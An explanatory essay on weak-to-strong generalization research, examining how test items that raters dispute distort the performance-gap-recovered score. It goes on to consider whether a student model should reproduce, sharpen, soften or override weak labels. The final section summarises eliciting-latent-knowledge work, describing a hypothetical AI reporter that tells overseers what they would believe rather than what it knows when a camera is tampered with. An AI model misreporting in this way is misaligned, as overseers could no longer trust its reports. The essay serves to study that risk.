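# What counts as success for a strong student on ambiguous weakly labeled items

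## Weak-to-strong experiments and items whose right answer people dispute

A capable machine learning model trained on labels from a less capable one often becomes more accurate than the model that produced the labels. This is called weak-to-strong generalization, and researchers study it as a stand-in for a problem they expect to face later, when people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. The experiments need an answer key to measure how much more accurate the capable model is than the weaker one. The key is easy to defend for most test questions, but there are some on which competent people still disagree after thinking about them. For those questions, it is unclear what the capable model should have learned and what its score measures.

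### The three models

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) described the design that later work has adopted in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. At OpenAI, they used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. For a typical language task, they split the training data in half and proceeded in three steps.

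1. They fine-tuned a small model on the gold labels of one half. A gold label is the single reference answer to an item, usually one rater's choice or a majority vote. This small model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor predicted answers for the other half, and they fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those predictions.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on gold labels. This copy, the strong ceiling, estimates what the large model can do when poor supervision does not hold it back.

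All three models then take the same held-out test, and the experimenter grades them against its gold labels. The usual summary is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 70% of the test items right, the student 85% and the strong ceiling 95%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 25 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.60. A student that copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0, and one that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 1. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on labels from the much older GPT-2. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the supervisor scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%, for a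 PGR of 0.46. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, one training method left the student at 62.2% when its supervisor had 64.9%, for a PGR of −0.11.

Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Researchers still try to raise this fraction, the PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents try to raise it on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods; the agents reached 0.97 in five days. A PGR of 0.97 leaves almost none of the gap, so whether the gap measured knowledge matters much more than it did at 0.23.

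A soft label is a probability, such as 0.8 for "yes", and a hard label is a single answer, such as "yes". Burns and colleagues trained their students on soft weak labels for the language tasks and human preferences, and on hard weak labels, the supervisor's top move, for chess puzzles. The gold labels were hard in all three settings.

### Four kinds of test item

Test items fall into four kinds, which the following invented examples illustrate.

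| Kind | Item | Gold label | What is going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Is 12 an even number? | Yes | Everyone gets it right, including the weak supervisor |
| Hard | Is 3,599 a prime number? | No | It is 59 × 61, and the weak supervisor often misses this |
| Mislabeled | Is a whale a fish? | Yes | One right answer exists, and the gold label is wrong |
| Contested | A friend asks if you like her haircut. You dislike it and say you love it. Was that wrong? | Yes | Three of five raters chose "yes", and the other two have not made a mistake |

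A contested item is one on which competent, informed raters still disagree after checking for mistakes. The human split is the proportion of these raters who choose each answer, here 60 to 40.

Accuracy treats all four kinds alike. A student loses as much for answering "no" to the haircut question as for calling 3,599 prime. All three terms of PGR are accuracy scores, so PGR measures recovered knowledge only if every test item has one right answer and the gold label gives it. The strong ceiling model is also trained on gold labels, so anything it learns about how that dataset's raters tend to answer disputed questions raises its score and is mistaken for capability.

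Mislabeled items already break the condition, and they are easy to overlook because they resemble hard items. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used an earlier re-annotation of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, that found label errors in 374 of 5,984 items (6.25%). Models did markedly worse on those items than on the rest. MMLU is not among the datasets of the original weak-to-strong experiments, but able models lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong. Sorting real items into the four kinds therefore requires evidence beyond model scores.

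### Datasets that strain the assumption

Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets. It is reasonable to assume that each item has one right answer in a dataset like SciQ, but that assumption is doubtful for at least seven of the 22 and for the preference data. The evidence for doubt is much stronger for some of these than for others.

Four of the seven come from ETHICS, a collection of everyday moral scenarios that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built with crowdworkers in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). The tasks are to judge whether a reason for treating someone differently is reasonable (justice), whether an excuse or a duty is reasonable (deontology), whether a character trait fits a person's behavior (virtue), and which of two situations is more pleasant (utilitarianism). Hendrycks and colleagues wanted no moral dilemmas in the collection. They had new workers relabel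 every example and threw out those with low agreement. They required agreement from four of five workers for justice and deontology, all three for virtue, and only a majority of seven for utilitarianism.

Such filters reduce the number of contested items but don't remove them all. If the whole population of raters divides evenly on an item, the chance that at least four of five randomly chosen raters endorse the proposed label is 6 in 32, or 19%. The chance that three of three endorse it is 12.5%. The utilitarianism filter is the loosest, because the chance that a majority of seven endorse the proposed label on a single comparison is 50%.

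In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, relabeled 100 random prompts from each of the deontology, virtue and utilitarianism sets. They disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs, though with only 100 pairs the true rate could easily be 11% or 27%. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context before anyone could answer them correctly. A philosopher's disagreement with a crowdworker doesn't show whether an item is contested or just mislabeled, but in either case its gold label is an unreliable standard.

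However, EleutherAI, an open-source research group, repeated the experiment with open models and found no gap to recover on three of the ETHICS sets. The weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. No model should be able to predict the labels so well if narrow votes had decided many of them more or less by chance. But the scores are strange, because the best models of 2020 were far from perfect on every ETHICS task, and here a model with half a billion parameters made almost no errors. Some regularity in the reformatted data may reveal the answers, in which case the scores are weak evidence about whether people agree.

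The evidence is more direct for Social IQa, a set of three-choice questions about social situations whose gold labels came from a majority of five annotators. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) sampled 125 of these questions and had raters judge the plausibility of each answer separately on a five-point scale. In 28 of the 125 (22.4%), the answer with the highest average was not the gold answer. One question says that Ash "redeemed themselves after retaking the test they failed" and asks how Ash will feel. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but the gold answer is not "proud". When other raters saw all the choices together and picked the best, however, their majority matched the gold label in over 87% of cases.

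The labels in Twitter Sentiment, a set of tweets marked positive or negative, are hard to trace to their source. Burns and colleagues credit the dataset to the 2019 paper on PAWS, a paraphrase dataset. This credit probably comes from a dataset card by the user carblacac on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, for a tweet corpus from 2012. The card's citation entry uses the key for the PAWS paper, and its section on the annotation process contains only a placeholder. If Burns and colleagues used this corpus, we don't know how many people read each tweet or how often they disagreed. There is some reason to expect disagreement, because tweets can be sarcastic or mixed in sentiment.

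The case of ANLI rests on argument alone. Each item pairs a passage with a statement, and the original label records whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). Burns and colleagues merged "neutral" with "contradiction" into a single "no" class, so raters who disagree only about which of those two applies now give the same answer. Raters can still disagree about whether a statement is entailed or neutral. Suppose that in the passage Maria takes the early train to Leeds, and the statement is that she reached Leeds that day. One careful reader thinks the statement follows, while another points out that trains break down. The merger also creates an ambiguity, because a "no" now covers both false statements and statements that the passage cannot decide.

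Human preferences between chatbot replies are the clearest case of items whose right answer people dispute. Each item in OpenAI's dataset has a conversation, two possible replies and a label, which is 1 if the labeler preferred the second reply and 0 otherwise. When one reply is brief and the other thorough, the gold label may reflect little more than that labeler's taste. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap on this task, though disagreement among labelers is only one possible reason.

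### How the yes/no format removes the record of disagreement

Burns and colleagues turned every language dataset into a balanced set of yes/no questions. They split each multiple-choice question into one item per candidate answer, labeled 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They kept equal numbers of correct and wrong answers per question. In datasets where one class still made up more than 55% of the items, they dropped items from it at random until the classes were equal. Lang and colleagues prepared their multiple-choice data in much the same way.

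The procedure makes very different datasets comparable, because guessing scores 50% on every task. But the converted items don't show how many raters agreed on the gold answer. A question on which all five raters chose the gold answer and one on which only three did would each yield an item with label 1 and an item with label 0. Random dropping does not help, because it takes no account of agreement. In many cases the vote counts were missing before conversion, because the makers of the original dataset had published only the winning answer.

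Conversion also changes the question. A rater who picks "relieved" over "proud" is saying which answer is better, but may well think both are fine. The yes/no version of a question about Ash keeps the gold answer and one of the others. If the other is "proud", the student must reject an answer that raters scored 4.8 out of 5. The student sees one answer at a time, as Palta and colleagues' plausibility raters did. Their 22.4% is therefore probably a better guide to the converted data than the 87% from raters who saw all the options.

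Readers cannot check from the published results whether such datasets behaved differently, because Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their plots with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality. For example, a reader cannot tell which results come from the ETHICS sets and which come from SciQ.

### Two meanings of a label near 50%

With the vote counts gone, the only sign of doubt the student sees is the weak supervisor's own probability. A weak label of 0.5 can mean that the supervisor cannot tell, as with 3,599, or that nobody can settle the matter, as with the haircut. A student that can factor 3,599 should confidently answer "no", whatever the weak label. On the haircut question, even a more capable student should not answer confidently either way, because that would misrepresent the state of opinion. The experimenter has to choose what it should answer instead.

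A supervisor can be well calibrated on both hard items and disputed ones, so good calibration does not separate the two. A supervisor is well calibrated if, among the items it labels 0.7, about 70% have the gold label "yes", and Burns and colleagues report that their weak labels were typically well calibrated. A supervisor might label 100 hard arithmetic items 0.5, half of which have the answer "yes". A student that is good enough at arithmetic gets all 100 right. The supervisor might also give 0.5 to another 100 items like the haircut question, where raters are evenly divided and the gold label is whichever answer happened to get three votes out of five. About half of these will be "yes" as well, so the supervisor is equally well calibrated on both sets. But however well the student understands the questions in the second set, its expected score there cannot rise above 50 unless it knows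 which five people the dataset's makers asked.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models are less certain about moral scenarios that people dispute than about clear-cut ones. They collected about 1,000 disputed scenarios from a Reddit forum, where users' votes on each had split no more unevenly than 60–40. In random pairs of one disputed and one clear-cut scenario, the three models they tested were more uncertain about the disputed one 56%, 58% and 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. A large current model may do much better, but these 2020 models are about the size of the weak supervisors in many weak-to-strong experiments. A student that gets a 0.5 from such a supervisor learns very little about whether people dispute the item.

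## Sorting test items into clear, hard, mislabeled and contested

A weak supervisor's probabilities reveal little about which test items are contested, so an experimenter has to ask people. A vote alone is not enough, because a three-to-two split may come from a real dispute or from two raters who misread the question. The following procedure separates these cases by having raters explain their answers, which they may then withdraw.

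1. Several competent raters answer each item independently. They see it in the same yes/no form as the student and don't see the gold label.
2. Each rater writes one sentence explaining the answer.
3. A few weeks later, every rater judges whether each explanation makes sense, including their own, without knowing who wrote it.
4. The experimenter discards the answers that do not survive. An answer survives if its writer still accepts the explanation and at least one other rater accepts it too.
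5. If two answers survive, the item is contested. If only one survives and the gold label differs from it, the item is mislabeled, and the experimenter corrects the label.
6. An item with one surviving answer is clear if the weak supervisor usually gets it right and hard if it often doesn't.

Suppose five raters are asked whether 3,599 is prime. Three say yes, because no small number divides it, and two write "59 × 61". Anyone can check the multiplication, so the three withdraw their answer. On the haircut question, some raters write that a friend deserves the truth and others that a small kindness does no harm. Each explanation makes sense even to people who would answer differently, so both answers remain.

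The weak supervisor is used only at the last step. Raters must establish that an item has one right answer before the weak supervisor's failure on it can show that the item is hard.

### Disagreement that more ratings do not remove

Most of the evidence for this procedure comes from natural language inference, the passage-and-statement task used in ANLI. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new ratings for each of 3,113 items from SNLI and MNLI, two older datasets for this task. They chose items on which only three of the original five raters had agreed. New raters had to pass a test on easy items. About one in ten of the items they then saw had a known answer, and the researchers blocked anyone who scored below 75% on these.

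Items with the same narrow vote turned out to be very different. One passage describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. The original raters voted three to two for "entailment", but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neutral", so the item was probably mislabeled. Another passage describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The original vote was again three to two for "entailment", but the new raters split 50–50. Across the full collection, called ChaosNLI, the majority answer changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

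The new splits were also stable. Nie and colleagues had another 100 people rate a sample of 200 items from each dataset, then measured the distance between the two groups' splits on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The distance was 0.06 on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI, while the best language model they tested was 0.22 from the human split on SNLI and 0.31 on MNLI.

However, a 50–50 split could come from a hundred people who were each unsure rather than from people with opposing views, because raters were told to pick the best category even when they felt uncertain.

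In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) distinguished shared uncertainty from disagreement by having raters move a slider from "definitely not true" through a neutral middle to "definitely true". If everyone is unsure, the ratings gather in the middle, and if people take sides, they form two clusters. The researchers showed 500 pairs of sentences from five datasets to 50 raters each. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. Most pairs had a single cluster, but about 20% had a substantial second one. The extra curves generally predicted the held-out ratings better, so these clusters reflect something that other raters share.

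Work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggests that giving raters more context will not reliably settle a contested item. They showed raters 300 word pairs alone, in sentences, or with a full paragraph of context. Ratings spread out more as context grew, with a variance of 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They treat this result as exploratory, since longer texts also demand more attention and tired raters are less consistent.

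### How many raters an item needs

Few test sets have close to 100 ratings per item, and a handful of raters can easily all agree on a contested item. If a proportion p of all competent raters would answer "yes", n raters chosen at random all agree with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Human split | All 3 raters agree | All 5 agree | All 10 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 60–40 | 28% | 9% | 0.6% |
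| 80–20 | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 90–10 | 73% | 59% | 35% |

Three raters miss the disagreement on one in four evenly split items, and ten miss it on almost none. To have a 95% chance of seeing any disagreement, an experimenter needs 14 raters for an 80–20 item and 29 for a 90–10 item. The experimenter should decide how small a minority matters before hiring the raters.

Adding raters also adds mistakes. Raters in the study by Nie and colleagues settled at about 92% accuracy on items that nearly everyone agrees about. At that rate, at least one of ten raters will give a stray answer on 57% of such items. Vote counts alone would therefore make over half of the clear items look slightly contested, which is the main reason to ask raters for explanations.

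The number of raters also matters for estimating the best score any model could get. On the haircut question, where raters split 60–40, a model does best by answering "yes". That answer matches a single randomly chosen rater 60% of the time and the majority of five randomly chosen raters 68% of the time. Disagreement among raters therefore limits accuracy, and this limit doesn't depend on the strong ceiling model's abilities.

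Small panels make this ceiling look too high. If raters in general split evenly on an item, the lowest error rate a model can expect against a random rater is 50%. An experimenter who estimates that rate from the minority's share of the panel will get 25% on average with three raters, 31% with five and 38% with ten.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the minimum error a classifier could reach on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labeled with emotions by an average of 3.4 raters each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimate was 25.8% from the raw label counts and 39.1% from a method designed for small samples. A standard classifier had an error of 38.8%, which is well above the first estimate but about equal to the second.

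Allowing for rater mistakes widened the range further. The estimated unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A share above 100% is impossible, so at least some of these estimates are too high. Inoshita claims only that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. Anyone with three ratings per item should be similarly cautious about estimating how much a student can still improve.

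A split estimated from so few people is also a poor training target. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that when items have only a few ratings, models trained on hard labels predict the full human split better than models trained on soft labels built from those ratings.

### Asking for reasons and judging them

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested the explanation step on 500 of the MNLI items from ChaosNLI. The four raters were the first author and master's students in computational linguistics. In the first round, each rater gave every item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations in total. At least a month later, the same raters judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it, making 7,732 judgments in total. A label counted as an error if everyone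 who had proposed it for that item rejected their own explanation in this second round.

By this standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. Agreement among the raters (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the explanations whose writers still accepted them. It reached 0.69 when they instead kept those that at least two of the other three raters accepted.

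Yet much of the disagreement remained. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 under the writers' own judgments and to 1.28 under their peers'. An item can have at most three labels, so an average of 1.50 means at least 125 of the 500 items still had two or more. These proportions would be lower in an ordinary test set, because all 500 items came from a collection chosen for low agreement.

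One item shows why the rule for survival matters. According to the passage, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "neutral" because the passage gives no maximum, and all four raters accepted their explanations. One chose "entailment", with an explanation that all four later rejected. The last chose "contradiction" because the passage gives the price in cents, not dollars. This rater later rejected that explanation, but two of the others accepted it. The item has one right answer if the writer's verdict decides, but it is contested if the peers' verdict decides. The procedure above requires acceptance by both the writer and a peer, so it would keep only "neutral".

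Good explanations take a lot of rater time. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to about 20 minutes of rater time per item. An experimenter who doesn't have time to do this for a whole test set can still sort a random sample. Sorting 300 items would take about 100 hours, and an estimate that 20% of the test set is contested would then have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

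### Differences between raters

The results of such a procedure depend on who the raters are, and a statistical framework from 2026 makes it possible to measure how much. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label in the way that survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire, as an imperfect measurement. In words, their model is:

observed label = f(shared answer + personal reading, item difficulty, rater's habits, passing slips)

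A personal reading is a stable difference in what a rater thinks the right answer is. Item difficulty makes everyone less reliable on an item, habits such as strictness follow a rater from item to item, and slips have causes such as tiredness. Contested items are the ones where personal readings differ. If a rater rates each item only once, we can't tell whether an unusual answer was a personal reading or a slip, which is another reason for the second round.

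Chew and colleagues applied the framework to the VariErr judgments to estimate how much the chance of accepting an explanation varied with each factor. The variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for particular pairings of writer and judge, and 0.02 for writers. In a separate analysis, raters differed greatly in how often they rejected their own explanations, while the item made almost no difference. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable personal views.

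The evidence for this seems mixed. By the paper's criterion, personal views should make the variances for writers and pairings much larger than the variance for items. But the variance for items is four times that for pairings. The pairings also include raters judging their own work, which people may be inclined to accept whatever their views. With only four raters, all these estimates are rough.

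The figures are more useful as a warning about small panels. An average judge had about a 90% chance of accepting a typical explanation. That chance falls to 76% for a judge one standard deviation stricter and rises to 97% for one equally lenient. The chance that raters rejected their own explanations varied even more, from about 2% to 21% across the same range of one standard deviation either side of average. A single rater who rarely rejects their own explanations could therefore make many items look contested if only the writer's verdict counted, and a lenient panel could do the same if only the peers' verdict counted. Requiring both verdicts gives some protection, though nobody has tested that rule on these data.

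### Why models cannot do the sorting

Many of the items on which the weak supervisor has low confidence are hard rather than contested. Setting all of these items aside would be the simplest way to filter out contested items with a model, and faster than rating them, but it would also remove the questions on which a student can outperform its supervisor.

The method would also miss contested items on which the supervisor is confident. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared people's ratings with the probabilities from BERT, a 2018 language model, and found that its confidence reflected the dataset more than the item. On SNLI, it typically put most of its probability on one label, even for sentence pairs that raters disagreed on. On another dataset, it nearly always spread its probability across labels, even where people agreed.

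Another option is to rank items by how large a model must be to answer them correctly. Burns and colleagues defined an item's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that consistently predicts its gold label after training on gold labels. In their example, four models increase in size, and all but the second are right. The item gets the difficulty of the third model, because every model from that size up is right. They used this measure to select easy training items, and it works well for that if the gold labels are correct.

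This difficulty scale fails to separate hard items from mislabeled and contested ones. If "Is a whale a fish?" has the gold label "yes", a model that knows whales are mammals will miss it however large the model is, so the item goes to the very top of the scale. For an evenly split item, suppose that each of four models has an independent 50% chance of matching the gold label. Half the time the largest model is wrong, which puts the item beyond every model tested. Another quarter of the time the largest is right and the next largest is wrong, which gives the item the highest difficulty on the scale. Three quarters of such items would therefore look extremely hard, although a better model would have nothing to work out. Real models tend to make the same choices, so the true proportion could be quite different.

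There is some evidence that disputed items look hard when judged by model accuracy. Nie and colleagues sorted their items by level of human agreement and found that the accuracy of the models they tested fell from about 90% at the highest level of agreement to about 50% at the lowest.

Burns and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier and used its choices to rank questions by difficulty. The ranking matched human difficulty levels fairly well for mathematics but not for some language tasks, where GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder. Even a perfect difficulty ranking would not show which items people dispute.

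Models that read the raters' explanations do better, but they still mistake many disputed labels for errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4 score the explanations in VariErr and listed the 100 labels that scored as most suspect. Of these, 46 were errors, about the same as the 47 found by counting the other raters' approvals. At least 43 of the remaining 54 were valid labels on items with more than one valid label. A current model might be better at telling errors from disputes, but an experimenter would need human judgments like these to find out.

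A check that takes less work is to have a second labeler answer every item and look at the disagreements. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, did this with 1,065 test items for a small model that routes and classifies messages. One language model had written the items and their gold labels, and a model from another family labeled them again. The two differed on 37 items (3.5%). The small model was wrong on 39.9% of those and 12.2% of the rest, so disagreement between labelers helps identify items where errors are common.

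However, about 125 of its 140 errors (89%) were on items where both labelers agreed. Even if either labeler's answer counted as correct, accuracy would rise only from 86.9% to 88.0%. Disputed labels clearly don't explain most of the model's errors here. But no person labeled any of these items, and the makers of the dataset had already dropped items on which the first model changed its answer on a second pass. Khan and Misri say that their results are not evidence about human labels, and a test set of moral questions could look very different.

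A second labeler's disagreement with the gold label doesn't show whether an item is contested or mislabeled, but a panel can start with the items where the two disagree. The panel should also rate a random sample of the other items. When people are evenly split on an item, a second human labeler will agree with the gold label half the time, so a panel that looked only at disagreements would miss about half of the most contested items.

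## Deciding whether the student should reproduce, sharpen, soften or override

Once raters have found the contested items in a test set, the experimenter has to decide what a good student would answer on them. Consider this item: "Dana ate the slice of cake that her roommate had left in their shared fridge for four days. Was that wrong?" Suppose that 70 of 100 competent raters say "yes" and 30 say "no", and that both groups stand by their answers after reading each other's explanations. The weak supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.70. The student can respond to this label in four ways:

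- reproduce it, by answering 0.70 too
- sharpen it, by taking the same side with more confidence, such as 0.99
- soften it, by giving less confidence, such as 0.50, or by marking the item as undecided
- override it, by taking the other side, such as 0.10

Each of the four options has defenders, but most of these defenders were writing about how to label data or build chatbots, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a student that sees only a weak label.

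### Matching how people divide

The main argument for answering 0.70 is that it accurately records how people split on the question. Plank (2022) makes this argument about datasets in general in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Plank calls plausible differences between raters "human label variation" and reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. A single gold label discards the variation along with the errors.

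Many researchers who share this view call it perspectivism. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. Weak perspectivists collect labels from many raters but combine them into one label. Strong perspectivists, as *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes them, keep the full distribution of labels and treat it as the thing to study. A weak perspectivist could still give the cake item the single label "yes", so only the strong version makes 0.70 the target.

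One reason to keep the minority's labels is that the minority may know more. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) separate two meanings of "bias" that they think researchers often confuse: statistical deviation and prejudice. A rater whose label is far from the average is biased in the statistical sense. But that rater may belong to the community a comment is about and understand the comment better than the other raters do, in which case any prejudice is in the average label.

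A model can also match the human split in its behavior. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a reference population does. They see this as crucial for simulating a population or testing survey questions, but they describe three limits. Somebody has to choose the population, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious one. The model would often voice a common opinion even if it was harmful. Random variation between answers is also a fault in any system whose behavior people need to control tightly.

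These arguments favor copying the human split, but a student that reproduces copies the weak label. The two match here only because the example sets both to 0.70. A real weak supervisor might give 0.70 because it only half understood the question. There is also little reason to reproduce as a general habit, since a student that did so on every item would have a PGR of 0.

### Giving every item one answer

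Standard practice favors sharpening. Plank divides methods for handling disagreement into those that resolve it and those that embrace it. Researchers resolve it by combining the labels, usually by majority vote, or by dropping the items on which raters disagree. Combining was still the most common approach in 2022. Plank found that even most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement tested their methods against single gold labels. Fleisig and colleagues suggest this is because a model typically produces one output, and researchers have few ways to judge that output except by comparing it with the combined label.

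A better argument for sharpening than habit is that some systems have to treat like cases alike. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) give the example of a social media company that removes posts under a written policy and needs a model that applies the policy, however much users disagree with it. For this they recommend "prescriptive" labeling, in which guidelines set out one belief and raters apply it whatever they think themselves. The alternative is "descriptive" labeling, in which raters give their own views and the dataset works like a survey. Another advantage of writing the belief down is that people can read it and object to it.

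A majority vote doesn't provide such a policy, because its result can depend on who votes. On the cake item, five randomly chosen raters would produce a majority for "no" 16% of the time. Röttger and colleagues warn that datasets whose makers never chose between the two kinds of labeling neither show the range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently.

Sharpening also hides the dispute from anyone who uses the student's answers. A probability of 0.99 on the cake item looks the same as a probability of 0.99 that 12 is even. This can lead to bad choices later. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines how researchers select a language model to grade other systems' outputs when many items have more than one "correct" rating. Common validation methods selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several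 correct ratings.

### Listing the reasonable answers

The argument for softening is that people should be able to tell from the student's confidence which answers they can rely on. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, mixed solutions to school math problems with political claims about what ought to happen. They wanted very high scores for correct solutions, very low scores for incorrect ones and intermediate scores for the political claims. None of the methods they tested did this reliably, though they didn't test any weak-to-strong methods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, want something similar from reward models, which score chatbot replies during training. They think a reward model should treat two replies as tied, or give the preferred one a smaller advantage,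 when people disagree about which is better.

These proposals can lead to different numbers, since a smaller advantage is compatible with 0.70 but a tie means 0.50. Canavan and colleagues used a target of 0.5 for every political claim when they trained a fully supervised model for comparison. That target doesn't distinguish a claim that people accept by 90 to 10 from one that splits them evenly. It is also ambiguous, as any label near 50% is.

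A written answer can avoid both problems. Sorensen and colleagues describe a second kind of pluralism, Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of views the public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. On the cake item, its answer would include both that the cake belonged to the roommate and that leaving food for four days suggests nobody wants it. If 100 people asked a distributionally pluralistic model, about 70 would get "yes" and 30 would get "no", so each person would see only one side. With an Overton-pluralistic model, all 100 would see both sides, but they wouldn't learn that the split is 70 to 30 unless the model added it.

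It is realistic to ask a chatbot to present several reasonable answers, which is called Overton pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary training is compatible with this, because long conversational answers typically include a few perspectives already. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to do it directly. But a student in a typical weak-to-strong experiment answers "yes" or "no" with a probability, so it cannot present several answers. The experimenter would have to add an "undecided" option or ask for a written answer.

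Critics of softening worry about false balance, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second condition lets in popular mistakes: if 40% of people wrongly think that 3,599 is prime, "prime" seems to qualify. The experimenter can prevent this by checking for mistakes before treating an answer as reasonable. Softening is harmful on hard items because it would hide the knowledge that weak-to-strong experiments try to bring out.

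### Disagreeing with the weak label

Overriding is the reason for running weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues want the student to learn what the supervisor intends without copying its mistakes. One property they look for is the ability to disagree with a weak label when it is wrong.

On a contested item, a student can override its supervisor by moving toward the majority view or away from it. Suppose the weak supervisor gives the cake item 0.30, although 70% of people say "yes". A student that answers 0.70 overrides its supervisor but agrees with most people. To do this, it only needs to know better than the supervisor what people think. If the weak label is instead 0.70 and the student answers 0.10, the student sides with the minority and needs a reason to think the minority is right. The raters' checks have found no mistake on either side, so the appeal to intent and mistakes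 gives no such reason.

The student can have reason to depart from a split in expert opinion when the dispute is about an unsettled fact. Mathematicians might split 70 to 30 on whether an unproved conjecture is true. If the student finds a counterexample, it should answer "no" with confidence, regardless of the weak label or what most mathematicians expected.

Overriding the supervisor is much harder to justify in matters of taste. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for getting answers from a model without human labels. To show its limits, the researchers pretended to like poems about the sun. They built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, counted that one as better, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. They had designed the task to be impossible, since nothing a model knows about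 good poetry points to that preference. A student with weak labels could do better by learning the preference from them, but if it overrode them, it could only replace the supervisor's taste with another.

### Predicting what people would say

A student that answers 0.70 on the cake item might have thought about the cake or only predicted the raters. Work on eliciting latent knowledge, meaning getting a model to report what it knows, treats this difference as a serious safety problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. The AI can predict the results of plans too complicated for people to follow, including plans that tamper with the camera. People therefore train a part of it, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

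Training could produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" reports what the AI's own model of the world implies about the diamond. The "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Both answer correctly whenever people can see what is going on, so they do equally well in training. But if a thief removes the diamond and makes the camera show a fake one, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the training data ever make mistakes, the human simulator copies those mistakes, so training favors it.

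Burns and colleagues share this concern about students, and they think their experiments may understate it. Their student models were not trained to imitate small models during pretraining, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

An experimenter has to use hard items, preferably ones that most people get wrong, to tell a student that predicts people's answers from one that works out the answer itself. Suppose that 60% of people would say at first that 3,599 is prime. The student that predicts people's answers gives "prime" a probability of 0.60, and the one that does the arithmetic gives it about 0.01. Contested items can't distinguish the two students, since both could reasonably answer 0.70 on the cake item.

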